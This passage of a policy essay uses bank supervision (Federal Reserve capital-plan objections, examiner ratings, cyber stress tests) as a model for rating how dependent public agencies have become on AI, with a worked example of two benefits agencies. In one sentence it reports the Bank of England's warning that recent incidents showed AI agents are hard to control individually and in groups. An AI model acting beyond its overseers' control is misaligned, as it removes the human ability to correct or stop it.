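| Projection methods | Loss estimates respond to the scenario | The model for a major portfolio used very little data and did not respond to the scenario |

None of these weaknesses led to an objection by itself, and banks that failed generally had several. The legal grounds for an objection were broad and did not specify how many weaknesses were enough. According to the Federal Register (2019), the Federal Reserve could object if a bank had serious unresolved supervisory problems, if its assumptions or methods were unreasonable, or if its planning or payouts were unsafe or unlawful.

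### Four banks that failed with enough capital

In 2014 the Federal Reserve reviewed 30 banks' capital plans and rejected five, but only one of the five banks, Zions, had too little capital. *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) reports each bank's lowest tier 1 common ratio, a forerunner of the CET1 ratio, in the severe scenario. The required minimum was 5 percent.

| Bank | Lowest ratio | Result |
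|---|---|---|
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Failed on planning |
| Santander (US business) | 7.9% | Failed on planning |
| HSBC (US business) | 6.6% | Failed on planning |
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Failed on planning |
| Capital One | 5.6% | Passed |
| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | Passed |
| Zions | 4.4% | Failed on capital |

RBS Citizens failed despite having the fifth-highest ratio of all 30 banks. Examiners found weak internal controls and poor methods for estimating its revenue and losses under stress. At Santander, they found problems in nearly every part of the planning process, including the systems that gave managers information.

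The Federal Reserve's objection to Citigroup's capital plan was a closer decision. Citigroup had trouble projecting revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and its own stress scenarios did not cover all of its activities. Supervisors had pointed out some of these problems before. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that Citigroup had made considerable progress in managing risk and that no single weakness was serious enough for an objection, but it objected because of the weaknesses taken together. In a weighted sum, Citigroup's progress might have offset some of them.

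The 6.5 percent figure came from the Federal Reserve's own models, so it could be right even if Citigroup could not calculate it. That inability still mattered, because a real crisis would not follow the supervisor's scenario, and Citigroup would have to estimate its losses without one.

The two kinds of failure also required different fixes. Zions was 0.6 percentage points short and could calculate how much capital would close the gap. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs fell below other minimum ratios under their original plans, then passed after reducing their planned payouts. Citigroup had no such option, because extra capital would not have improved its projections, and it had no measure of how far it was from passing.

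The penalty was nevertheless financial. The four banks that failed on planning could continue their existing payouts but not increase them until the Federal Reserve approved a new plan. Restricting payouts directly reduces the shortfall at a bank with too little capital, but for Citigroup it served only as an incentive to improve. A government could use a similar incentive for AI dependence by barring an agency from handing further decisions to AI until its staff could check the decisions it had already handed over.

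### From four objections to none

The four banks had until June 2014 to submit new plans. They asked for more time, and the Federal Reserve (2014) moved the deadline to January 2015, when the next round of plans was due. Citigroup, HSBC and Citizens passed that round. Santander failed again, and Deutsche Bank's US business also failed, according to the Federal Reserve (2015).

| Year | Banks subject to a qualitative objection | Failed on planning | Failed on capital |
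|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 30 | Citigroup, HSBC, RBS Citizens, Santander | Zions |
| 2015 | 31 | Deutsche Bank, Santander | None |
| 2016 | 33 | Deutsche Bank, Santander | None |
| 2017 | 13 | None | None |
| 2018 | 18 | Deutsche Bank | None |
| 2019 | 5 | None | None |

Over these six years the Federal Reserve rejected nine plans because of poor planning and one because of too little capital. Without the qualitative objection, every bank would have passed from 2015 on. In 2018, Deutsche Bank's US business easily cleared the capital test, but a week later the Board unanimously rejected its plan, citing "widespread and critical deficiencies" in its planning controls, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Deutsche Bank’s US operations fail second leg of Fed stress tests* (2018).

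The Federal Reserve could also let a bank proceed with its capital plan on condition that it fix its weaknesses by a deadline. It did this with Bank of America in 2015, Capital One in 2017 and Credit Suisse's US business in 2019. This let the Federal Reserve respond to problems that were serious but did not justify blocking the plan.

The results in the table depend on which banks were reviewed and what standard they had to meet, as well as on how well they planned. The number of banks under review fell from 33 to 13 between 2016 and 2017, so some banks could no longer fail. The standard also rose over time. Daniel Tarullo, the governor then in charge of bank supervision, wanted steady progress every year. In American Banker's *Fed Still Sees Flaws in Banks' Capital Planning*, he defended this as a "demanding, but still realistic, glide path" to the high standards that the Federal Reserve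 wanted. Raising expectations gradually is sensible if the aim is to improve planning, but it means that a pass in 2014 and a pass in 2017 do not represent the same quality of planning. Passes by large and small banks are not equivalent either, because examiners expected more of the largest banks.

### Why the Federal Reserve ended the objection

The Federal Reserve withdrew the objection in stages. In 2017 it exempted banks with less than $250 billion of assets and relatively simple businesses. In March 2019 it exempted any bank that had faced the review for four years and passed in the fourth. That left five of the 18 banks in the 2019 review subject to the objection, all of them US businesses of foreign banks. The Board approved the change 4 to 1, with Governor Lael Brainard voting against it, according to RegReport's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won’t use ‘qualitative objection’*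 (2019). Since the 2020 review, no bank has been subject to the objection.

The Federal Reserve (2019) gave banks' progress as its main reason. It had introduced the objection to make banks repair the weaknesses that the crisis had exposed, and most of them now met its expectations or came close. It had also built much of the same assessment into its regular supervision. Examiners would continue to compare banks' planning throughout the year, and a bank with poor practices could still get a bad rating or face enforcement action.

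Several commenters on the proposal also said that a public rejection could surprise a bank and disrupt markets. They wanted supervisors to handle planning through the usual private channels. Two commenters wanted to keep the objection, one of them because it helped protect the integrity of the data in banks' stress tests. An episode from 2015 supports that concern, since capital figures depend on the reliability of the systems that supply their data. Four banks had submitted incorrect data, and the Federal Reserve had to publish corrected capital ratios, which were higher, a week after the original results.

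The argument from success is also incomplete, because if banks improved their planning for fear of a public rejection, some might put less effort into it once that fear was gone. The banking blog Digital Finance Analytics made this point in 2019 and reported a related criticism by the credit rating agency Moody's, which said the change would leave the public knowing less about the quality of banks' planning. Outsiders cannot easily check whether planning has since got worse, because the Federal Reserve keeps its supervisory ratings confidential.

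### Federal and state examiners at the same banks

Confidential ratings also make it hard to find out whether two examiners would judge a bank the same way. The best evidence comes from smaller American banks, which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting. Both groups of examiners use the CAMELS scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

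*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation as a natural experiment. The law determines whose turn it is, so neither federal nor state examiners can choose to inspect a bank when it looks weak. The researchers could therefore compare the ratings that the same bank received from each. Comparing only average ratings would have been less informative, because federal examiners could have given worse ratings if they inspected worse banks. The main sample, as described in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, consisted of inspections from 1996 to 2010 of state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion of assets and ratings of 3 or better. Examiners visited each bank every 12 or 18 months.

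Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Suppose, for illustration, that state examiners downgrade 5 of every 100 banks they inspect and federal examiners downgrade 10. Most ratings would be the same under either, but a large share of the downgrades would depend on which examiner inspected the bank. A bank's rating could also alternate between 2 and 3 even if the bank itself had not changed.

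Banks also reported worse loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios in their own figures under federal examiners. A tougher examiner may make a bank admit that a borrower is unlikely to repay, which reduces its reported profits. Supervisory judgment therefore affects a bank's capital figure, even in a test that appears purely quantitative.

The rotation alone cannot show which side was right. Tough examiners might have been needlessly harsh and harmed borrowers in ways the ratings would not record. Later outcomes suggest that leniency was often a mistake. In an early version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues (2012) reported more bank failures and problem banks in states with lenient supervision. In a later version, they found that a state's leniency toward a particular bank predicted severe distress at that bank. This evidence is only suggestive, because states may have been most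 lenient where the local economy was already weak.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to how much each regulator cares about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that state examiners are lenient with banks that might later hire them. A regulator responsible for both promoting a country's AI industry and rating the country's dependence on AI would have the same kind of conflict, even if all its officials were honest.

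The study is limited as evidence about CCAR because it covers small banks, most of the inspections took place before CCAR existed, and a CCAR decision went through several committees. It also compares institutions, so it does not show how much two examiners in the same office would disagree. Still, these examiners had a written scale, a long tradition and real accounts to inspect. Officials rating something as new as loss of epistemic autonomy would have none of these and would probably disagree more.

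### What judgment can catch

The strongest argument for judgment is that an examiner can notice a problem that nobody thought to measure. No capital ratio would have shown that managers misled their directors about a repair, or that a bank left a known risk out of its scenarios. Someone could now design an indicator for either problem, but only because an examiner found it first. This would be valuable for AI dependence, where analysts are unsure what to look for. For instance, an examiner visiting a benefits agency might learn that reviewers have authority to reverse the AI's decisions but have stopped doing so because each reversal requires a written apology to the software supplier. An override rate would show that reversals were rare without explaining why.

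Supervisors' judgment is also harder to game than a formula, because examiners may ask about anything. A bank that knows the formula behind a stress test can move money into assets that score well without becoming any safer. Banks can still learn to please examiners, for example by writing long documents about a planning process that nobody follows. Examiners could expose this by comparing the documents with what staff do, but that takes time and skill.

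It is difficult to show that these judgments were correct. Credit Suisse, whose US business got only a conditional pass in 2019, lost about $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, and UBS took it over in 2023. Examiners may have detected something important. But Citigroup and Santander's US business failed the review and did not collapse, perhaps because the objections made them improve or because their weaknesses were never that dangerous. Nine objections in six years are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

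### US supervisory ratings in 2026

The Federal Reserve now expresses most of this judgment through a rating system for large financial institutions, which it adopted shortly before it limited the objection. Examiners rate three components: capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Each gets one of four grades, which from highest to lowest are "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", and two levels of "deficient".

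Until recently, a deficient grade on any component meant that a bank was no longer "well managed", a status it needs to make some acquisitions and enter new lines of business. In effect, each component had a minimum grade. The Federal Reserve relaxed the rule in November 2025. In 2026, acceptable grades on two components can compensate for the milder deficient grade on the third, so that the bank still counts as well managed.

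In August 2022 examiners rated Silicon Valley Bank's governance and controls deficient but found its capital and liquidity acceptable. Under the current rule, the bank would have counted as well managed. It failed in March 2023, with its reported capital well above the minimum, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Supporters of the current rule can answer that the deficient grade did not save the bank under the old rule either. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr and published that April, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, and that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Examiners had noticed many of the bank's problems, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

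### Cyber tests that measure recovery

Supervisors also use judgment in stress tests of banks' computer systems. These tests focus on whether a bank can continue its services or restore them quickly after a cyberattack, rather than on how much money the attack could cost.

In 2024, the European Central Bank (ECB) tested how 109 banks would respond to a hypothetical cyberattack that overcame every preventive measure and corrupted the databases behind each bank's core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and supplied documents showing how they would activate their crisis plans, inform customers and authorities, identify the affected services, keep those services going by other means, and restore the data from backups. The ECB chose 28 of the banks for closer examination, which required a real recovery of their systems and a visit from supervisors.

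The ECB expressed its overall findings in words. In July 2024 it concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but still needed to improve them. It wanted banks to meet their own recovery targets, understand their dependence on outside technology suppliers and estimate the losses from an attack more accurately. Each bank received its own feedback, and supervisors used the findings in their annual review of the bank. The ECB had said beforehand that the test would not directly change its guidance on how much capital a bank should hold.

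The Bank of England has run cyber stress tests since a 2019 pilot. In its 2022 test, firms had to respond to an attack that corrupted retail payments data. The Bank compared their responses with an impact tolerance, the longest disruption to a service that is considered acceptable. For payments, this meant completing them by the end of the day they were due. The Bank published general lessons in 2023 without naming firms or grading them pass or fail.

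| Review | What supervisors assessed | How they expressed the result | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve qualitative review | Quality of capital planning | Objection, conditional pass or pass, with written reasons | Limits on payouts after an objection |
| ECB cyber test, 2024 | Response to corrupted databases and recovery from backups | Overall findings in words; private feedback to each bank | Banks fix weaknesses; findings enter the annual review |
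| Bank of England cyber test, 2022 | Ability to restore retail payments in time | General findings without firms' names | Firms use the lessons to improve their recovery plans |

An impact tolerance has some of the advantages of a hurdle rate. If a firm must restore payments within 24 hours and takes 30, every supervisor would calculate that it missed the limit by 6 hours. But hours are useful only for comparing outages of the same service. Six hours without salary payments is more harmful than six hours without a bank's marketing emails, so adding them together would be pointless.

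Meeting a time limit can also be the wrong goal. A firm that resumed payments before removing corrupted data could spread errors to other firms, so missing the deadline might do less damage. The Bank of England recognized this when it designed its 2022 cyber stress test. Although the limit is a number, deciding to wait would require judgment.

These tests resemble the withdrawal test. A benefits agency could set a similar limit, such as paying every urgent claim within three days of losing its AI system, and then rehearse meeting it with part of its staff. The result would give some evidence about skill and human oversight. Political agency and epistemic autonomy are harder to test this way, because there is no single service to restore and no agreed time by which voters should have recovered their influence.

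### The Bank of England's plans for AI stress tests

Some of these tests will soon include AI. In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the financial authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI. It called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' behavior, to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI.

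The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the criticism but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. She described three kinds of work:

- The Bank was analyzing how different paths of AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, so that its wider stress tests would cover a broad enough range of outcomes.
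- It was working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests.
- With authorities abroad, it was studying simulations of AI trading agents to find out when they might all buy or sell at once and make a market crash worse.

This fell short of a promise to run a separate AI stress test. Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but the risk could grow quickly. Given this, adding AI to existing tests is a reasonable first step, because the Bank already knows how to run them and firms know how to respond.

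The Bank of England became more concerned during the year, and in its November *Financial Stability Report* it warned that AI was making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It noted that AI agents were becoming more sophisticated and that recent incidents had shown how difficult they are to control, individually and in groups.

The Bank of England also announced that its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test would include a scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the test will examine how individual firms and the sector respond to such an incident and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact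 on their risks over the next two years. The Bank is also updating CBEST, in which testers imitate real attackers to find weaknesses in a firm's security, and it planned a December exercise on how the authorities would coordinate their response to several AI incidents at once.

All of this concerns financial services. The 2027 test could show whether a bank can restore payments after an AI-assisted attack, but it is not designed to assess whether the bank's staff still understand its lending decisions, whether customers form their own opinions, or whether citizens influence the government. A bank could succeed in a resilience test by restoring every service within an hour with a second AI system that its employees understand no better than the first, which would leave human oversight as weak as before.

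One of the authorities' concerns, financial firms' reliance on the same suppliers, is closer to dependence. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would put their services to the financial sector under direct oversight. Breeden replied in April that the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had not designated anyone. In October an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. Such an exercise can reveal how many firms rely on the same supplier, which tests of individual firms may miss.

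### Safeguards on judgment

Supervisors have developed several ways to make judgment more consistent and easier to challenge, the most basic of which is written criteria. The Federal Reserve told banks in a 2015 guidance letter what it expected of their planning, with higher expectations for the largest. It based each decision on those expectations instead of on a bank's rank among its peers. Officials did rank the banks to check that they were treating similar cases alike, but a low rank was not a reason for an objection. This distinction would matter for AI dependence because, if every agency lost the ability to oversee its AI systems, an examiner who only compared agencies with one another might rate them all as average.

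People can still interpret written criteria differently, as the CAMELS ratings show. The Federal Reserve tried to reduce these differences by using two kinds of team. One team knew a single bank well and mainly assessed its governance, risk management, internal controls and scenarios. Other teams examined one practice, such as estimating loan losses, across many banks. Senior officials from different parts of the Federal Reserve then checked whether the ratings followed the published expectations, rested on enough evidence and reflected the seriousness of each problem. The recommendation went through further review before the Board voted. Comparing one practice across many banks served a similar purpose to the imaginary countries in V-Dem's surveys, which help show which experts are strict.

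This was thorough, but it did not provide an independent second rating, because many of the teams assessed different things and those who reviewed the ratings could see them. For independent ratings, two teams would have to judge the same evidence without knowing each other's answer. Suppose each team wrongly passes or fails 10 percent of organizations, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of organizations. They will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent, and a senior panel can study those cases closely. If both teams read the same misleading briefing, they may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be only weak evidence that their ratings are correct.

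Published reasons let outsiders check a decision. The Federal Reserve published a paragraph or so on each objection. Readers could learn that Citigroup had trouble with its projections, but not how serious the trouble was. GAO found in 2016 that the many levels of review helped ensure consistency, but that the Federal Reserve had not disclosed enough for outsiders to fully understand its method or its reasons for objecting. The Federal Reserve had also published no examples of good planning practice since 2014, although banks had to meet its expectations every year. It generally agreed with GAO's recommendations.

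Openness could make supervisors' judgment easier to optimize against. If supervisors published every question and its weight, banks could prepare for those questions and neglect everything else. Supervisors can avoid most of this problem by publishing general expectations before a review and detailed reasons after it, while leaving examiners free to choose what they investigate. They would still have to withhold some details, such as a security weakness that an attacker could use. The ECB and the Bank of England therefore published only sector-wide findings, which protects firms but prevents the public from holding individual firms to account.

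Finally, an organization that disagrees with a judgment needs a way to appeal it. Under the capital plan rule, a bank could ask the Federal Reserve's Board to reconsider an objection or hold an informal hearing. This was a limited safeguard, because the Board had made the original decision. Since 1994, Congress has required federal bank regulators to offer an internal appeal of examiners' decisions more generally, heard by someone who does not report to the official who made the decision. Julie Andersen Hill found in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) that banks rarely used these appeals. Banks may be reluctant to antagonize examiners who will return the next year.

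Appeals also correct only the ratings that are too harsh, because a bank has no reason to challenge a lenient one. For AI dependence, a lenient rating might harm claimants or voters who never learn that there was a rating. An agency could balance this by having a second team re-examine a random sample of the organizations that passed. The evidence on state bank examiners suggests that such checks are worthwhile, since the banks these examiners treated most leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

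## One scenario scored three ways

A second team may also disagree with the first because it uses a different method. In a hypothetical case, two public benefits agencies, A and B, lose their AI service for 60 days. Caseworkers have to decide claims themselves, as they did before AI. At A they are slow and make many mistakes. At B they handle new claims fairly well, but the reasons for the AI's earlier decisions are held in the supplier's system, so when a claimant appeals against one of those decisions, staff often cannot tell whether the AI was wrong.

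### Weights and limits

A panel scores each agency's losses from 0 (none) to 100 (total).

| Loss | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 20 | 55 |
| Skills | 60 | 20 |
| Epistemic autonomy | 20 | 30 |
| Political agency | 20 | 20 |

Two of the four scores come from tests. The skills score is the percentage fall in correct decisions per caseworker compared with before the agency adopted AI. For the oversight score, testers hid 100 wrong decisions among the AI's earlier decisions, and the score is the number that staff failed to reverse in time. The other two scores are the panel's opinions of how far officials can form their own view of who needs help, and how far claimants and elected representatives can still influence the benefit rules.

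If the panel gives skills a weight of 0.4 and each of the other losses 0.2, the totals are:

- A: 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 36
- B: 0.2 × 55 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 29

Other rules give other verdicts on the same scores.

| Rule | Agency A | Agency B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.4 on skills | 36 | 29 | A is worse |
| Weight of 0.4 on oversight | 28 | 36 | B is worse |
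| Equal weights | 30 | 31.25 | B is slightly worse |
| No loss above 50 | Fails on skills | Fails on oversight | Both fail |
| No loss above 58 | Fails on skills | Passes | Only A fails |

A panel could defend either set of unequal weights, favoring skills if it is mainly worried about claimants during the outage, or oversight if it is mainly worried about the years of AI decisions before and after. With a weight of 0.2 on each of the other two losses, the agencies tie when skills have a weight of about 0.307 and oversight about 0.293. A panel that weighted skills and oversight equally would therefore find almost no difference between the agencies' scores, even though their problems are very different.

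### Accuracy, speed and correct decisions

The score of 60 for A's skills also depends on a choice. Before the agency adopted AI, a typical caseworker decided 12 claims a day and got 90 percent of them right. During the outage the same caseworker decides 6 a day and gets 72 percent right.

| Measure | Before AI | During the outage | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 72% | 0.80 |
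| Claims decided per day | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Correct decisions per day | 10.8 | 4.32 | 0.40 |

The choice of measure can decide the result before anyone discusses weights. The panel used correct decisions per day, so it recorded a loss of 60. If it had used accuracy, the loss would have been 20, the same as A's other three losses. A's total would then be 20 whatever the weights, so A would pass the limit of 50, and no weights could make it worse than B. If the panel had used speed, the loss would have been exactly 50, and the result would depend on whether the limit was "50 or more" or "more than 50".

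Accuracy can change without a change in speed. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about SNAP, the US program that helps low-income households buy food. Caseworkers who worked alone got 49 percent right, while those who saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was 96 to 100 percent accurate got 76 percent right. The median time per question was almost the same, at 38 seconds without a chatbot and 37 seconds with one. If an agency lost a chatbot like this, its caseworkers' accuracy might fall by about a third with no loss on a measure of speed. The experiment compared different people with and without help, so it does not show that anyone had lost a skill.

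Counting correct decisions per day treats a wrong decision as no worse than a late one, but a family that waits two weeks for a payment may be better off than one that is wrongly refused and never appeals. Officials could instead ask whether claimants get an answer in time. SNAP staff in Kansas have 30 days for a standard application and 7 for an urgent one, according to the Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *Reviewing Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Error Rates and Benefit Card Transactions* (2026).

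Suppose A has the same 30-day limit, starts with no backlog, receives 12 claims a day per caseworker and decides them in order. Without the AI, each caseworker decides 6 claims a day, so a claim filed on day 30 is decided on day 60. If the AI returns on day 60 and the agency again decides at least 12 claims a day per caseworker, no claim waits longer than 30 days and A just meets the limit. If each caseworker decided only 5 claims a day without the AI, the longest wait would be 35 days and A would fail.

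A measure based on money would produce yet another result. SNAP's payment error rate is the total overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of benefits, excluding errors below a tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024 (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). Suppose A pays 100 households $360 a month each, about the Kansas average, and gets 28 of the payments wrong, so its accuracy is 72 percent regardless of the size of the errors. If each error is $50, the payment error rate is zero. If each is $292, the average overpayment that the Kansas auditors found, the rate is 28 × 292 / 36,000, or about 23 percent.

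None of these measures counts people who never get as far as a decision. GBH's *Understaffed DTA faces steep SNAP penalty risks* (2025) reports that the average Massachusetts caseworker handles about 1,300 cases, up from 800 to 900 before 2020, and that three-quarters of callers trying to reach one cannot get through. A withdrawal test that gave caseworkers completed claims would miss this problem.

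### Equal medians with different reasons

Three supervisors then visit each agency and rate it from 1 (minor weaknesses) to 4 (severe weaknesses). Agency A gets 2, 3 and 3, and agency B gets 2, 3 and 4. The median is 3 for both. The averages are 2.67 and 3, which would rank B as worse, but averages are unreliable on an ordinal scale. Using the worst rating would also rank B as worse, but it would let one harsh supervisor decide the result.

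The supervisors' written reasons are more useful than any of these summaries. Supervisors at A report that caseworkers know the rules but work slowly and often miscalculate irregular income, and they recommend regular days without AI and more trained staff. At B, the supervisor who gave the 4 found that staff could not reverse a wrongful refusal until the supplier sent them the AI's record of the case, which took weeks. The remedy is a new contract under which B keeps those records itself. An official who saw only the two medians might send both agencies on the same training course, which would not give B's staff the records they need.

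The reasons also make the 4 easier to challenge, since B could do little with the number alone. If the supplier usually sent records within a day and the supervisor had seen an exceptional delay, B could point this out.

### Four methods and five functions

For AI dependence, each method can do some of what the capital figure does for a bank supervisor.

| Function | Pricing | Multi-criteria scoring | Withdrawal test | Supervisory judgment |
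|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add different losses | Yes, if people accept the prices | Yes, but the weights act as prices | No, except within one task | No; supervisors weigh losses without a formula |
| Compare organizations | Yes | Yes, but the order can change with the weights | Yes, for the same task and baseline | Roughly, since supervisors differ |
| Set a threshold | Yes, as a sum of money | Yes, as a limit on the total or on each loss | Yes, with a measurable distance to it | Yes, as a grade, but with no measurable distance |
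| Prescribe a remedy in the same unit | Gives a budget, which may not buy the missing ability | No | Shows how much performance to regain, but not how | Describes the remedy but does not size it |
| Check the projection afterwards | Only for damage with an observable cost | Only by scoring the real event again | Yes, by repeating the test or watching a real outage | Partly, from what happens later |

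Pricing comes closest to the capital figure in theory, but it would not have settled the disagreement between the panels. An analyst who put the same price on every point of loss would find that B costs more, by 125 to 120, which is the equal-weights result expressed in money. The withdrawal test is the only method that improves on the capital figure in any way, because an agency can switch off its AI in one office, whereas a supervisor cannot stage a recession to check a bank's projected losses. That advantage applies only to skill and part of oversight, since no one can switch off AI for an electorate and then measure its influence.

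Every method handles the remedy poorly. This problem would remain even if analysts agreed on a perfect score, because it has little to do with measurement.

### Six months to raise capital, a year to train a caseworker

A bank can repair a shortage of capital within months, as the first Federal Reserve stress test shows. Supervisors published the results on 7 May 2009, in a joint Federal Reserve release. The ten banks that fell short needed $185 billion, but the Federal Reserve (2009) counted the equivalent of $110 billion as already raised, contractually committed or covered by better earnings. That left about $75 billion to raise by 9 November. On that day, the Federal Reserve (2009) reported that nine of the ten had raised enough and that the tenth, the car lender GMAC, was expected to get the rest from a government program. The banks had issued $39 billion of new shares and similar capital,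 converted $23 billion of existing preferred shares into common shares, and gained $9 billion by selling businesses or portfolios.

Any of these routes would work, because a dollar of capital absorbs losses wherever it came from. The supervisor could give each bank a capital target and a deadline and let the bank choose the method. A can't get its missing skill from investors in that way, and the people who have it may already have left.

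Kansas officials told the Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit that benefits staff take about a year to train fully and that turnover has recently been about 30 percent. If A retrained 100 caseworkers under those conditions, about 30 would leave during the year and most of their replacements would still be learning at the end of it, leaving A with roughly 70 fully trained caseworkers. A's older staff, who once did the work without AI, might relearn it in less than a year, but even three months would be too long for a 60-day outage. The agency would have to build up the skill beforehand, as a bank holds capital before a recession.

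Kansas also shows that repair can be slow even when the target is clear. Its payment error rate has been above the federal threshold of 6 percent since 2019, and its federally required corrective plan was still open in January 2026. This is not evidence about AI, since the audit cites complicated rules as well as turnover, and the agency attributes about half of the errors to recipients. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, has also noted that high staff turnover has meant a loss of knowledge.

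Improvements also take time to appear in the figures. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* explains that states usually approve households for 6 or 12 months, so reviewers who sample this month's payments will find errors that caseworkers made long before any retraining. APHSA (2026), an association of public human services agencies, also said that sustained progress takes time. Both had reason to ask for patience, since CBPP, a research group, was campaigning for a delay and APHSA represents the agencies whose performance the error rate measures. But the lag follows from the length of the approval periods, and it would affect any score based on decisions already in force.

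The cheapest way for an agency to lower its error rate may make it more dependent on AI. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which experienced staff check SNAP cases before payment. Choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI that flags specific discrepancies. The simulation assumes that the AI catches 80 percent of the errors it could detect from the case file, which nobody has shown in practice. If it worked that well, a state trying to get its error rate below 6 percent would have good reason to buy it. If the agency already used AI to assess claims, a single AI outage would then stop both the assessments and the checks.

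Political agency doesn't even have a training period to estimate. Suppose A's AI service has drafted the benefit rules for ten years, and the council committee that used to debate them has stopped meeting. The council could re-create the committee in an afternoon, but its members would still have to learn what the rules do, and claimants' groups would have to be persuaded that attending was worth their time.

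### Measured floors, written findings and no total

A government could combine the methods by setting a floor wherever a test can measure performance, relying on supervisors' written findings where no good measure exists, and never adding the results together. The results for A and B might look like this.

| Harm | Evidence | Floor | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skills | Correct decisions per day, compared with before AI | 50% | 40%: fails | 80%: passes |
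| Loss of oversight | Hidden errors reversed in time | 50 of 100 | 80: passes | 45: fails |
| Loss of epistemic autonomy | Supervisors' written finding | None | Officials can defend their own view of who needs help | Officials often repeat the AI's summaries |
| Loss of political agency | Supervisors' written finding | None | Claimants' groups still get rules changed | Claimants' groups still get rules changed |

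Officials learn more from this table than from totals of 36 and 29, because it shows each failure with the evidence needed to choose a remedy. B cannot offset its missing records with competent caseworkers, and nobody has to decide how many hidden errors equal one percentage point of skill.

The government would also need to plant errors in ordinary work to see whether staff catch the errors, because they could do well in a withdrawal test and still approve bad decisions every day. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, caseworkers got 75 percent of the easy questions right on their own but only about 30 percent when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer.

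The closest precedent is the Federal Reserve's three-part rating system for large banks. In 2025, the Federal Reserve asked whether it should add an overall grade. No commenter was in favor and several argued against it (Federal Register, 2025), so the Federal Reserve kept the three grades separate.

Even without a total, someone must decide whether the bank or agency has passed, and that requires a rule for combining the results. Until recently, one deficient grade failed a bank. Randal Quarles, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, called this rule the "ascetic principle", according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 banks failed under it. The new rule, which tolerates a single mild deficiency, would have failed 10 of them on these grades alone, or 14 once the ratings of their subsidiaries and US operations were included. The old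 rule would fail both benefits agencies, while the new one would pass both if their failures counted as mild.

Michael Barr cast the only vote against the change. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2025), he objected that a bank could have serious deficiencies in areas such as cybersecurity and internal audit and still count as well managed. He considered an overall grade a more moderate alternative because it would let supervisors judge the bank as a whole.

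That is a good argument against a rule that only counts failures, since such a rule cannot distinguish a narrow failure from a disastrous one. But an overall grade would again let supervisors trade one weakness off against another without saying how much each counts. A written overall opinion without a grade would keep some of the benefit.

### Arbitrary floors and unranked failures

Any floor treats similar organizations very differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. From October 2027, states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the benefits. According to NCSL, which represents US state legislatures, they will pay 5 percent of benefits for error rates from 6 to 8 percent, 10 percent for rates from 8 to 10, and 15 percent for anything higher. Nebraska recorded 5.9 percent in fiscal year 2025. In a state that distributes $403 million in benefits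 a year, as Kansas did, a rise from 5.9 to 6 percent would cost about $20 million.

States with error rates above about 13.3 percent can start paying a year or two later than other states. In the first year, a state with a 12 percent rate could owe 15 percent of its benefits while a state with a 14 percent rate owed nothing.

The graded shares do provide a way to rank organizations that fail, but only because every state fails on the same measure. A is 10 points below its floor and B is 5 points below, but those points measure different things, so a government with money to help only one of them would have to use judgment. It might choose B because a new contract is quick and cheap, or A because its claimants are waiting for money to buy food. It could also announce in advance that failures of oversight always come first, but that would give skills a weight of zero whenever the two conflict.

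Floors can also distort behavior, especially if only one carries a financial penalty. The federal government monitors states on timeliness and access to SNAP as well as accuracy, but the new cost share depends on accuracy alone. Chohlas-Wood notes that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the program to avoid the cost. An agency under a floor for accuracy without AI could meet it by turning away complicated claims. Even without a published total, unequal penalties work much like weights because managers can see from them which result matters most.

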